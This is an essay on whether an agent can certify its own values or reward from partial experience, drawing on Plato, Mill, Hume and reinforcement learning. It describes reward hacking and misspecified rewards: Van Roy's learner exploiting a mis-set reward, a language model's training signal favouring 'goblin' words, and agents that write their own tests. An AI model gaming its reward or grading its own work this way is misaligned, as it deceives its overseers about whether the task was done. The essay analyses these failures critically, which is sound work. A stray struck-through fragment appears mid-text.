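# Can an agent certify its own values or reward when it has experienced only some of its options?

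## What would an agent have to show to certify its own values?

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person picking a career, a firm picking a supplier, or a program picking its next move in a game. It chooses by ranking its options against some standard. A person uses their values or preferences, while a learning program usually uses a reward, which is a number it receives after it acts and is trained to increase. An option can be as small as one move or as large as a whole way of life, and most agents have tried only a few of their options.

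An agent that has experienced only some of its options may want to know whether its favourite is really the best, and whether it is ranking them by the right standard. Plato posed this problem as a contest between three ways of life in which one of the contestants is also the judge. Some software agents now face it too, because they write the tests by which they judge their own improvements, a practice that *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines.

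### Two claims that are easy to confuse

For example, an agent scores its options from 0 to 1. It has tried A and B, scoring them 0.6 and 0.4, but has never tried C. When asked how it is doing, it answers that its values are sound and that A is the best option it could choose.

That answer contains two claims. The first is that A is best by the agent's own standard, meaning that nothing else available, including C, would score above 0.6 on the agent's scale. The second is that the standard is right, meaning that the scale gives high scores to the things that deserve them.

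Either claim can be true while the other is false. If C would score 0.3, then A is best by the agent's scale, but the scale may still be a bad one. Someone who ranks restaurants by the weight of the food can rank them all correctly and still not know which serves the best meal. If C would score 0.9, the agent is wrong about A, even if the scale is excellent. People confuse the two claims because they cite the same scores as evidence for both.

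What "right" means depends on the agent. If somebody built the agent, its standard can in principle be checked against what the designers want, and it is right if it ranks outcomes as they would. A person has no designer to consult, and philosophers disagree about whether a person's values are right because they match some independent fact or only because that person would endorse them on fuller reflection. On any of these views, "right" has to mean more than that the standard is the agent's own, or every agent's standard would automatically be right.

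In a few domains, the claim about the standard is easy to establish. In *Reward Learning* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Van Roy gives the example of chess, where a designer can write down the whole standard as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. The only difficulty is finding the winning moves. Outside such domains, he argues, writing down an accurate standard is hard and perhaps impossible. Learning a standard from people's judgements still leaves open whether it is accurate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reward models (models trained on human or machine judgements to predict how good an output is), preference data and written principles all move the problem into the specification itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues the same for programs that write code, because tests, scoring rubrics and reward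 models only approximate what the user intended. Passing every test therefore doesn't prove that the code does what the user intended.

### Certifying and being confident

Here, certifying a claim means establishing it with evidence that would have come out differently if the claim were false. The idea comes from the philosophy of statistics. In *Sensitivity and Severity*, Deborah Mayo (2023) holds that data warrant a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws, if it had any. She calls this severity. If nobody has done anything that could have revealed a flaw, there is no evidence for the claim, however well it fits the data. Epistemologists have a similar idea called sensitivity. *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) discusses a definition on which a belief is sensitive if the person would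 not hold it if it were false.

Being confident in a value is different from certifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) distinguishes psychological certainty, which is being supremely convinced, from epistemic certainty, which is a belief's having the highest possible standing as knowledge. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Certifying requires much more than Fred's conviction but less than epistemic certainty, since it does not require infallibility. It also comes in degrees, because a claim can be poorly, reasonably well or extremely well probed.

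Warrant is harder to distinguish from high probability. A single ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets will almost certainly lose. Yet Mayo denies that this warrants the conclusion that it *will* lose, because nothing has happened that would distinguish a losing ticket from a winning one. In a similar example from Gardiner and Zaharatos, security footage shows ninety-nine prisoners attacking a guard while one refuses to join in. Officials pick out a prisoner named Ryan and convict him because any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. The case against Ryan would have been exactly the same if he had been the one who refused.

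An agent with an untried option can be in the same position as those officials. Suppose it has met a hundred options that looked like C, and ninety-nine of them scored below 0.6. Betting on A would be sensible. But the agent has done nothing that would distinguish this C from a good one, so by Mayo's test it has not certified that C is worse. Certification is too much to ask for everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, but a sensible bet is less reassuring when the choice is hard to reverse or when the agent offers its verdict to others as proof.

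Two of Mayo's refinements matter for agents that judge themselves. First, a good test must also let true claims through. An agent that doubted every ranking it made would never endorse a bad one, but it would learn nothing from its doubts. Second, how someone arrived at a claim is part of the evidence. Mayo's example is Scott Harkonen, whose trial of a drug for a serious lung disease found no statistically significant benefit on ten endpoints. He then searched subgroups of patients until he found one that seemed to benefit. The data fit the claim about that subgroup well, but such a search would quite likely have found a subgroup that seemed to benefit even if the drug were useless. An agent that tries A and B, likes A, and then settles on a scale that puts A on top has chosen its values in much the same way.

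In the example, the agent scored A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 and has not tried C. It may well have certified that A beats B, because it tried both, and if B were better by its scale, B would probably have scored higher (provided that luck does not change the scores much). It has not certified that A beats C, because its scores for A and B would be the same whether C is worth 0.1 or 0.9. It has also not certified the scale itself, because A would score 0.6 on that scale whether or not the scale is a good one.

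Self-certification is the attempt to certify an option or a standard using nothing except the agent's own experience and judgement.

### Four ways a self-certificate can fail

*C may be better.* This is the gap in the record just described, and it is the only one of the four that the agent can straightforwardly fill with more experience, by trying C. Sometimes that is easy. But sometimes C is a drug, a war or a decade of somebody's life, and the reason for wanting a verdict in advance is to avoid the harm that trying it could do. There may also be far too many untried options to try them all. Three later questions cover this problem: whether having tried both sides makes someone a fair judge, what an agent can prove about options it has not tried, and how well people actually choose when they have sampled only some of their options.

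*Trying C may change the scale.* Suppose the agent scores A at 0.6 and guesses that C, which it hasn't tried, would score 0.3. After trying C, it scores C at 0.8 and A at 0.3. It may have discovered that C was good all along, or trying C may have given it a taste for C, as a habit can. The new scores are the same either way. The agent can't settle the matter by comparing C's new 0.8 with A's old 0.6, because the two numbers come from different scales, and each scale favours a different option. Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches something that nobody could know without it, or changes what the person values, or both. How such experiences affect the authority of the person who has had them is a separate question, under the heading of experiences that change their judge.

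*The scale itself may be in dispute.* Suppose a second agent has also tried A and B, and scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. The two agents agree about everything A and B contain but disagree about what is worth having. If the first agent defends A by citing its own score of 0.6, it relies on the scale that the second rejects, and the second can do the same for B. Letting both try C would not settle the dispute, because they would still judge it by different scales. Plato's philosopher faces this difficulty when he judges among the three lives, and the general question is whether a party to a dispute can also be its judge.

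*The numbers may be a bad measure.* Even when everyone agrees on what the scale should track, the agent's readings may not match it. Suppose A is worth 0.2 and B 0.7, but a faulty gauge reads 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The agent then prefers the wrong option even among those it has tried, and trying them again with the same gauge will only make it more confident. People make this kind of error when, for example, they mistake relief for happiness. The most precise work on the problem is in machine learning, where the gauge is software and researchers can sometimes compare its readings with what the designers wanted.

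### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. At each step, the program observes the *state* it is in, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that sets the reward for each state and action. The *policy* is the program's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

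Because total reward is what matters, a learner often does well to accept a poor reward now for better ones later, as a chess player gives up a queen to force a win. In this field, a state's *value* is the expected total reward from that state onward. This forecast has little to do with an agent's values in the everyday sense, whose nearest counterpart is the reward function.

A learner has to find out which actions are good by trying them, so it must balance using what it knows (exploitation) against looking for something better (exploration). If the agent from the example starts with an estimate of 0 for every option and tries A and B once each, its estimates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and still 0 for C. If it always takes the option with the highest estimate, it will now choose A as long as A keeps giving reward, and even a million more steps will teach it nothing about C. A common remedy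 is to make the learner choose at random one time in ten. With three options, it then picks C at random once in thirty steps on average. Another remedy is to start every estimate at 1, so that untried options look attractive until the learner has tried them.

These methods all support the claim about the option, because exploration helps a learner find which option scores highest under its reward function. The reward function itself comes from outside the learner. It defines the task, and ordinary training treats it as given.

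### When the reward is wrong

Let T be the true reward, which measures what the designers want the agent to achieve, and let O be the observed reward, the number the agent receives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified when T ranks some output x above another output y and O does not. By this definition, O need not equal T. If every observed score were double the true one, the ranking would stay the same and no harm would follow.

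When chance is involved, a correct ranking of single outcomes is still not enough. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and observed rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, so the ranking is correct. The agent can choose either the middle outcome for certain or a fair coin toss between the best and the worst. The toss is worth 0.5 on either scale, which makes it better than the middle outcome under the true reward but worse under the observed reward.

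Van Roy works through a toy world in which a small error does a lot of damage. It has three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with reward 20. Each attempt to move from the common state to the stepping stone has a one in a hundred chance of success. From the stepping stone the agent can go on to the goal or stay where it is, and after the goal it returns to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move on, which takes about 102 steps per round and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or roughly 0.19 per step.

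Suppose the designers mistakenly reward the stepping stone because it leads to the goal, giving it +1, a twentieth of the goal's reward, instead of −1. Continuing to the goal then earns an observed reward of about 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while sitting on the stepping stone forever earns 1 per step. A learner that maximises its observed reward therefore sits there. Its true reward, by the standard the designers had in mind, is −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy in this world can get. This learner may have tried every action in every state, and its claim about the option would still be correct.

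Language models provide a real case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. One such signal was supposed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". As creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied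 only to the Nerdy samples.

People found the fault when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and employees noticed the goblins. No evaluation score had collapsed. The company looked for the cause by comparing outputs that contained words like "goblin" with outputs that did not. The people who caught the error could see that mentioning goblins does not make an answer nerdier, and they knew this from something other than the reward. A later question is whether a learner that has only the reward to go on could catch such a fault. Two more questions extend this one to rewards learned from some options and then applied to all of them, and to language models that vouch for their own values and answers.

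## Does Plato's philosopher qualify to judge the three lives?

The people who noticed the goblins could check the reward against something else they knew. In Plato's contest of three lives, the judge is also a contestant, and it is less clear what anyone could check the verdict against. The contest comes from Book IX of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), where Socrates, the main speaker, offers three proofs that just people live better than unjust ones. In the first, he describes how miserable a tyrant is. In the second, the contest, he relies on the philosopher's judgment of which life is the most pleasant. In the third, he argues that much of what people call pleasure is an illusion. For Plato, a just person is someone whose reason governs the rest of the soul, so Socrates counts a win for the philosopher as a win for justice.

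Before he describes the tyrant, Socrates asks who is fit to say whether a tyrant is happy. He wants someone who can enter in thought into another man's soul, and who isn't overawed, as a child would be, by the pomp and the attendants. This judge should also have lived under the same roof as a tyrant and watched him among his intimates as well as in public. (Shorey guesses that Plato was thinking of himself and Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse.)

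The judge of the tyrant does not need to have been a tyrant. McAleer, in *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, connects this with an earlier passage in which a good judge recognises injustice through knowledge, without ever having been unjust. Nobody has to become a drug addict to assess an addict's life. Plato accepts close observation and understanding as enough to judge the tyrant, but he asks more of the judge of the three lives, who must have experienced the pleasures themselves.

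### How the philosopher wins

Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates divided the soul into three parts. People learn with the first part, and get angry, compete and care about their reputation with the second. The third, appetite, desires food, drink and sex, and also money, because money buys the rest. In Book IX, Socrates adds that each part has its own pleasure. Different parts rule in different people, which gives three main kinds of person: philosophers, honour-lovers and money-lovers.

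Money-lovers, honour-lovers and philosophers each say that their own life is the most pleasant. Money-lovers think honour and learning are worthless unless they bring in money. Honour-lovers find the pleasure of money vulgar, and the pleasure of learning empty unless it makes them admired. Philosophers rank the pleasure of knowing the truth far above the other two, which they call "necessary" because they would have no use for them if life didn't require them. Socrates limits the dispute to which life is more pleasant and less painful, not which is nobler. Nor does he rank pleasures by quality, as John Stuart Mill's competent judges later would. Glaucon, who is answering Socrates' questions, admits that he cannot tell which of the three is right.

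Socrates then asks what anyone should judge by. He answers experience, intelligence and discussion, and Glaucon can think of nothing better. Other translators use "wisdom" or "reason" for the second and "argument" for the third.

Most of the argument concerns experience. Like everyone, philosophers have had to taste the pleasures of gain since childhood, but a money-lover need never taste the pleasure of learning how things really are, and would find it hard to even if eager. People honour the rich, the brave and the wise alike when they achieve their aims, so all three types know what it is like to be honoured, but only philosophers know the pleasure of contemplating reality.

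Socrates treats the other two criteria briefly, saying that only the philosopher's experience has come with intelligence and that argument is mainly the philosopher's tool. If wealth were the best criterion, whatever money-lovers praised would be truest, and if honour and victory were, whatever honour-lovers praised would be. But the criteria are experience, intelligence and argument, so he concludes that what philosophers approve is truest. A philosopher therefore speaks with authority when praising the philosophical life. Socrates ranks the honour-lover second and the money-lover last.

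Plato's argument infers which life is best from the reliability of a judge. Sommerville (2019), in *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. The most reliable judge by the agreed criteria gives the most reliable verdict. The philosopher is that judge, and judges learning to be the most pleasant activity. So, on the most reliable verdict available, the philosopher's life is best. The argument does not explain what makes learning pleasant.

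For that reason Sommerville doubts that the argument would satisfy a philosopher. It amounts to telling philosophers to side with their own way of life because people like them, who are trustworthy, already do. Sommerville suggests that Plato aimed it at honour-lovers, who care more about a judge's merits than about the judge's reasons. That is a conjecture about Plato's purpose, but the complaint behind it applies to any agent that tries to certify its own values. Philosophers already knew that they preferred learning. Calling that preference authoritative adds nothing unless the three criteria pick out someone whose preferences match how pleasant the lives actually are.

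### What the philosopher has not tried

McAleer doubts that philosophers know much about being honoured. Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates concedes that the public thinks them vicious or useless, and Glaucon imagines people grabbing weapons at the idea of philosophers as kings. Socrates can argue that philosophers deserve honour, but his case for them as judges requires that they have received it. McAleer also doubts that money-lovers know as little of the pleasures of the mind as that case assumes, because an investment banker or a plumber may enjoy working out a hard problem.

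More experience could fill gaps like these. A city could honour its philosophers, and a banker could study geometry. But even a rich and famous philosopher would know wealth and fame only as a philosopher does, without loving them. This objection goes back at least to R. C. Cross and A. D. Woozley's 1964 commentary on the *Republic*, and it applies even if everyone has tried every option in the ordinary sense.

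Suppose a philosopher scores learning at 0.9 and making money at 0.2, while a money-lover gives the opposite scores. Both have tried both activities, but neither has had the experience that the other scored at 0.9. The philosopher's 0.2 measures how much making money pleases somebody who doesn't care for it, not the pleasure that the money-lover scored.

If that is right, the philosopher's ranking certifies very little, because it would probably be the same even if it were wrong. If making money were more pleasant than learning, a person who loves learning above everything would presumably still enjoy learning more and rank it first.

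### Can somebody compare whole lives objectively?

Julia Annas, in her introduction to the *Republic* (1981), and C. D. C. Reeve, in *Philosopher-Kings* (1988), defend Plato by arguing that reason can help us compare whole lives, even though it can't settle disagreements over particular pleasures, such as flavours of ice cream. Reeve notes that we can ask whether a pleasure pursued over a lifetime is absorbing, becomes boring, or necessarily brings pain or frustration. A sensible observer can often answer these questions without sharing the taste. For example, someone with no fondness for drink can notice that a heavy drinker needs more and more of it and enjoys it less.

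On this defence, the philosopher qualifies by having a broad sample of pleasures and being better at adding them up, and doesn't need to have felt what the money-lover feels. Annas allows that money-lovers may enjoy their lives as much as they think they do. Their mistake is failing to see that they would enjoy the philosopher's life even more.

In *Pleasure and Subjectivity in the Republic IX ‘Authority Argument’* (*Plato Journal* 25), Franklin replies that Plato's own account of the three types rules this defence out. Socrates assigns a "form of pleasure" to each type of person. Franklin reads this as the person's whole way of enjoying things, distinct from the pleasures that belong to the parts of the soul. Everyone has all three parts, so everyone can enjoy food, praise and learning to some degree. But the part that rules affects how a person enjoys all of them. When people honour a money-lover,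 she may feel some pride and also some contempt for the whole business. A philosopher may like the same food as a glutton and still find eating a minor part of life.

The differences between the types therefore do not shrink over whole lives, because each type's form of pleasure rests on a settled character and so lasts. A person can have another type's form of pleasure only by becoming that type of person. A philosopher who has tasted profit "from childhood" still lacks the money-lover's form of pleasure, because he has not spent his life loving money.

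Franklin adds that the defence seems plausible partly because it relies on the wrong examples. Addicts may well be bad at judging their own lives, but Socrates is comparing people who succeed at what they pursue. The money-lover is closer to an executive who has made her family comfortable and enjoys her work. She finds philosophy unappealing and often painful, and Franklin thinks she always will. She is not miscalculating when she says that she would enjoy her own life more than the philosopher's.

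I̶t̶

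## Does having tried both sides make someone a fair judge?

Franklin's executive finds philosophy painful and prefers business. If she has tried both, she has experienced both sides in the ordinary sense. Whether her preference is evidence about the two lives depends on what makes someone a competent judge of them. Mill gave the best-known answer in *Utilitarianism* (1863), and it isn't obvious that she would meet his standard.

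Mill defended the view that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a philosophy for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had mostly replied that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer than those of the body. Mill agreed, but he also thought that some kinds of pleasure are better than others simply as pleasures. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who have experienced both.

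### What Mill's test requires

The test has a weaker and a stronger form. One pleasure is *more desirable* than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to. It is *higher in quality* if competent judges would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other pleasure they could have. For example, reading is more desirable than eating if the judges clearly prefer an evening with a novel to a good dinner. It is higher in quality only if they would refuse to give it up for a lifetime of good dinners, even if reading left them restless.

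A judge needs more than to have tried both pleasures. Mill wants people who are equally acquainted with both and "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" them. Later in the chapter he adds that they should be in the habit of observing themselves.

Mill says that when competent judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final. This doesn't fit well with his definition, which requires all or almost all of them to agree. If 55 out of 100 judges prefer opera to cards, opera wins under the majority rule, but the definition gives no result. Mill accepts the vote because he thinks nothing better exists. He argues that even to find out which of two pains is sharper, we can only ask people who have felt both. He may be right that no better evidence is available, but that evidence can still be weak.

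Mill claims that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied fool. His conditions also explain why he ignores the opinions of the pig and the fool if they disagree, since they know only their own side, while the human being and Socrates know both. Their contentment doesn't count in their favour either, because Mill thinks a creature with few capacities is easy to satisfy without being happier.

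Socrates probably doesn't know both sides. He has tried the fool's pleasures without enjoying them as a fool does, just as Plato's philosopher has tried making money without enjoying it as a money-lover does. Mill's evidence is that few people would agree to become an animal, even for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool. But these people are predicting how a life they have never had would compare with their own, and Mill's own rule requires judges to have experienced both. His test works better for pleasures that one person can have in the same week, such as chess and beer.

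### People who knew both and chose the lower

Some people who know the higher pleasures choose the lower ones anyway. In many cases, Mill says, they have given in to temptation, just as people overindulge and ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. They still rank the higher pleasure above the lower, so what they choose on a given occasion doesn't show which they prefer in Mill's sense.

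A harder case is the person who begins with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and sinks into indolence and selfishness with age. Mill believes such people had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower ones. He compares this capacity to a tender plant and says most young people soon lose it if their work and company don't exercise it. They then turn to the only pleasures they can get or can still enjoy. Because they are no longer equally capable of both kinds of pleasure, they don't qualify as judges. Mill doubts that anyone who stayed equally susceptible to both has ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

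A lawyer who loved poetry at twenty might spend her evenings playing cards at fifty. If she says poetry is still better, Mill can explain her card-playing as giving in to temptation. If she says cards are better, he can reply that she has lost her capacity for poetry. If she had never liked poetry, he could say she never had the capacity. Mill can therefore discount her judgment whenever she favours cards, but he would presumably have counted it if she had favoured poetry.

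Suppose 100 people have tried both cards and poetry, and 60 prefer cards while 40 prefer poetry. If Mill treats a preference for cards as a sign of lost capacity, he excludes the 60, and poetry wins 40 to 0. A card player could equally treat a preference for poetry as a sign that someone never learned to enjoy cards, and cards would win 60 to 0. Neither result is evidence in Mayo's sense, because each side would have won regardless of which pleasure was better.

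Mill's explanation could be tested in principle, however. He says that people lose the capacity for a higher pleasure before they lose their preference for it, and that the capacity fades for lack of time, opportunity and suitable company. One could check whether the lawyer can still follow a difficult poem and be moved by it, or give her six months off work among friends who read and see whether the taste returns. If she enjoyed poetry as much as ever and still calmly preferred cards, her verdict would count against Mill. But the test only works if there is a way to recognise the capacity apart from the preference, and Mill doesn't offer one. He also doesn't ask how many people who prefer poetry fail his condition for judging because they never had much capacity for enjoying cards, food or drink.

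### Order, mastery and pride

Even a judge who can enjoy both pleasures experienced one before the other, and the order may affect her verdict. Most people enjoy food and play as children and come to poetry later. Mill says that once people become conscious of their higher faculties, they no longer regard anything as happiness that leaves those faculties out. People may therefore prefer poetry partly because they came to it second. We could check this by asking people who moved in the opposite direction, but Mill excludes many of them for having lost the capacity to enjoy the higher pleasures. A fairer panel would contain people who had come to the two pleasures in different orders and could still enjoy both. If they agreed, the order could not explain their agreement, although the experiences might still have changed them all in the same way.

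Someone who has sat through one opera has learned little about what opera offers, and Mill is right not to treat him as a judge of it. But if judges need years of practice, most of them will be people who liked the activity enough to continue. Suppose 100 children take up the violin and 90 dislike it and quit within a year. The other ten become skilled, and nearly all of them love it. A survey of skilled violinists would then find almost unanimous enthusiasm for an activity that most people who tried it disliked. The 90 may have missed a pleasure that comes only with skill, or they may have been right that the violin was not for them. Surveying the former pupils of a school that made everyone play for five years would be more informative.

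A judge's preference may also reflect something other than pleasure. Mill excludes preferences that come from a sense of moral obligation, but one of his own examples is that no person of feeling and conscience would choose to be selfish and base. Conscience almost certainly plays some part in that choice. He also admits that pride, or the love of liberty, power or excitement, could explain why people are unwilling to sink to a lower kind of life, though he thinks the best name for this unwillingness is a sense of dignity. Someone might refuse to become a fool because she would be ashamed to be one, without any view about which life is more pleasant.

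Mill replies that dignity is an essential part of happiness for anyone who has a strong sense of it. The refusal is therefore relevant to her happiness, because it shows that she, with her sense of dignity, would be unhappy at the thought of being a fool. But it doesn't show that the pleasure of thinking, taken by itself, is better than the pleasures a fool enjoys.

Mill's defenders often answer objections like these by saying that the judges' preferences are evidence of which pleasure is better, but don't make it better. His comparison with pain supports this reading, since nobody thinks a burn hurts more than a bruise because most people say so. On this view, pride and inexperience are ordinary faults in a judge, and the remedy is to find better judges. I think this is the best defence of the test, but it means that the majority can be wrong and that better judges could overturn its verdict.

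### Hume's true judges

Hume faced a similar problem about art a century before Mill, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He held that beauty is a feeling in the perceiver's mind, which suggests that nobody's taste can be mistaken. Yet he thought it as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton as to think a molehill as high as a mountain. His solution was that some people judge better than others, and that the "joint verdict" of these true judges is the standard of taste.

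Hume thinks a true judge needs good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice. Practice matters because first impressions are confused and some showy works please at first but soon grow tiresome. Comparison matters because a person who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. Hume is more specific than Mill about what counts as knowing both sides, since he requires a judge to return to the same work several times, in different lights, and compare it with works of other kinds and degrees of merit.

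Hume illustrates delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good except for a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. The key is good evidence that the men could taste what others missed, because its presence didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wine, but it doesn't prove that a taste of leather makes wine worse.

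Hume also handles disagreement differently from Mill, who would side with the majority of judges. When judges differ only in temperament or age, Hume thinks no standard could decide between them. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume sees no fault in any of these preferences.

### Can anyone find the judges without knowing the good works?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators tended to think Hume's account was circular. On their reading, good art is the art that true judges approve, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good art. Picking Mill's judges by their preference for poetry is the same mistake.

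Peter Kivy, in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), replied that only part of the account is circular. Hume describes practice as the frequent contemplation of beauty, and comparison as setting different degrees of excellence side by side. To know whether a critic has done these things, we must already know which works are beautiful or excellent. But people also show good sense and fairness outside criticism, so we can recognise a sensible and fair-minded person without checking her opinions of literature. Kivy argued that we can often recognise delicacy of taste in a similar way, because elsewhere Hume connects it with emotional sensitivity in ordinary life.

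Kivy still objected that saying a critic has good sense is partly praise. Suppose Smith defends a poem by citing a critic who likes it, and Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. They are now arguing about the value of the critic instead of the poem. If they try to settle that by appealing to some further quality, they may disagree about its value too, and Kivy called this an infinite regress.

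Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, thinks Kivy defended the wrong parts of Hume's account. Practice and comparison need not be circular, because they require only experience of enough works of enough kinds, including bad ones. The real difficulty is delicacy, because a person who feels the events of her life intensely may still lack delicate taste in painting. Hume recommends that such people cultivate this taste, which suggests that they don't already have it.

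Windsor's solution relies on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Hume's Paris and London, and nobody had to identify the true judges to discover this. Critics can draw general rules from works that have lasted, and use them as the drinkers used the key. Windsor gives the example of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's receding hand is too large. If a viewer notices the hand when her companion has missed it, and can cite a rule about proportion that they both accept, she has given some evidence of finer taste.

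This breaks the circle, but the test of time is a less independent check than the key. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and that people rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. In *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, Christopher MacLachlan points out that the key proved the two wine tasters right against the majority, whereas rules drawn from what has generally pleased people tend to support the majority against anyone who disagrees. Such rules can help identify judges without using those judges' own verdicts, but they still depend on other people's taste.

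### Why should anyone else care what the judges like?

Even if we found the true judges and they all preferred Milton to thrillers, a reader who enjoys thrillers might wonder why that should matter to her. Jerrold Levinson raised this question in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002). According to Riggle's *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (2013), Levinson holds that ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time, and that a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give such critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. The reader therefore has a reason to follow them, because they can enjoy things she is missing. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson's work and argues that we want a standard of taste so that we can predict which works will please us most.

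This gives the judges' verdict a practical use, but the prediction also depends on whether the reader could learn to appreciate Milton and what would happen to her other pleasures if she did. Hume says that greatly inferior work is painful to people who are used to the best. Suppose she now scores thrillers at 5, and learning to appreciate Milton would let her score him at 8 but reduce thrillers to 2. If she is too tired after work for anything but thrillers half the time, and reads Milton the rest, her average will still be 5. She may therefore gain nothing by becoming more like the judges, even if they are right about Milton.

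Levinson later also worried that if ideal critics all have the same preferences, people who develop their taste may lose what is distinctive about it. He suggested that critics could still choose differently among works they agree are equally good. Riggle doubts that such choices are enough to give someone a distinctive aesthetic personality, and questions whether having one is aesthetically valuable.

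### Choosing the judges before hearing them

The best way to avoid selecting judges by their answers is to decide who counts as a judge before anyone knows what they prefer. To compare poetry with cards, a researcher could recruit people who can explain a difficult poem and play a difficult hand well, including some who started with poetry and others who started with cards. She could include people who had since given up either activity, and let everyone answer in private so that nobody felt pressure to impress others. If 90 out of 100 then preferred poetry, that would be evidence that people with both skills usually enjoy poetry more, because the same procedure could have produced a majority for cards. Anyone similar to them could use the result to predict what she would enjoy.

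The researcher would still have chosen which skills a judge needs. Hume thought that everyone would agree on the value of good sense and freedom from prejudice, but Windsor notes that some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much sense. The researcher could recruit a panel of sober musicologists and a panel of intoxicated dancers without knowing how either would vote, and the two might rank the same record very differently. She could not use either panel's preference to decide which panel was better qualified to judge.

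## What if an experience changes the person who judges it?

The sober musicologists and the intoxicated dancers hear the same record in different states of mind, and neither panel can hear it as the other does. One remedy is to replace both panels with a single judge who has had every relevant experience. For a person choosing how to live, the natural candidate is herself, once she knows all the facts and has lived every option. Her verdict wouldn't be a stranger's, and it wouldn't rest on partial experience. But she would have to live through the options to know them, and some experiences change what people value.

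### What would you want if you knew everything?

Philosophers call theories built on this idea full-information accounts. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her. The other is that what moves her is a better guide to her good when she is well informed. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, her desire to drink it is poor evidence of what is good for her.

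In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire." For Brandt, a desire is rational if the person would have it after what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the person takes the accepted science of his day, the publicly available evidence and the principles of logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every item that could affect what he wants. Nobody tells him what to value. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear by going over the facts about dogs often enough.

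Brandt asks only for the facts available at the time. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. A smoker in 1900 could have reviewed all the scientific knowledge of the time without learning that smoking causes lung cancer, and he might still have wanted to smoke.

Peter Railton (1986) removes that limit and adds a step. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while fully informed and free of errors in reasoning (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will do him no good. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Murphy (1999) notes that among the best-known defenders of such views, only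 Railton appeals to desires about desires.

The extra step matters because a person who knows everything needs different things from one who doesn't. As crazy88 and a co-author point out in a post on the forum LessWrong, a person who wants to see a film needs to look up the times, but somebody who knows every cinema's programme doesn't. In Shemmer's example, a labourer's informed self has studied mathematics and loves proving theorems, but this gives the labourer, who has studied none, little reason to attempt a hard proof.

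### Why take the informed self's advice?

Velleman objects to Brandt that a person can picture the same facts in many ways, and that how he pictures them affects what he ends up wanting. For example, a film of a parachute jump may make him want to jump while a table of accident rates may put him off, even though both may be accurate. Picturing both vividly doesn't settle how much attention to give each. So there may be no single answer to what he would want after considering the facts.

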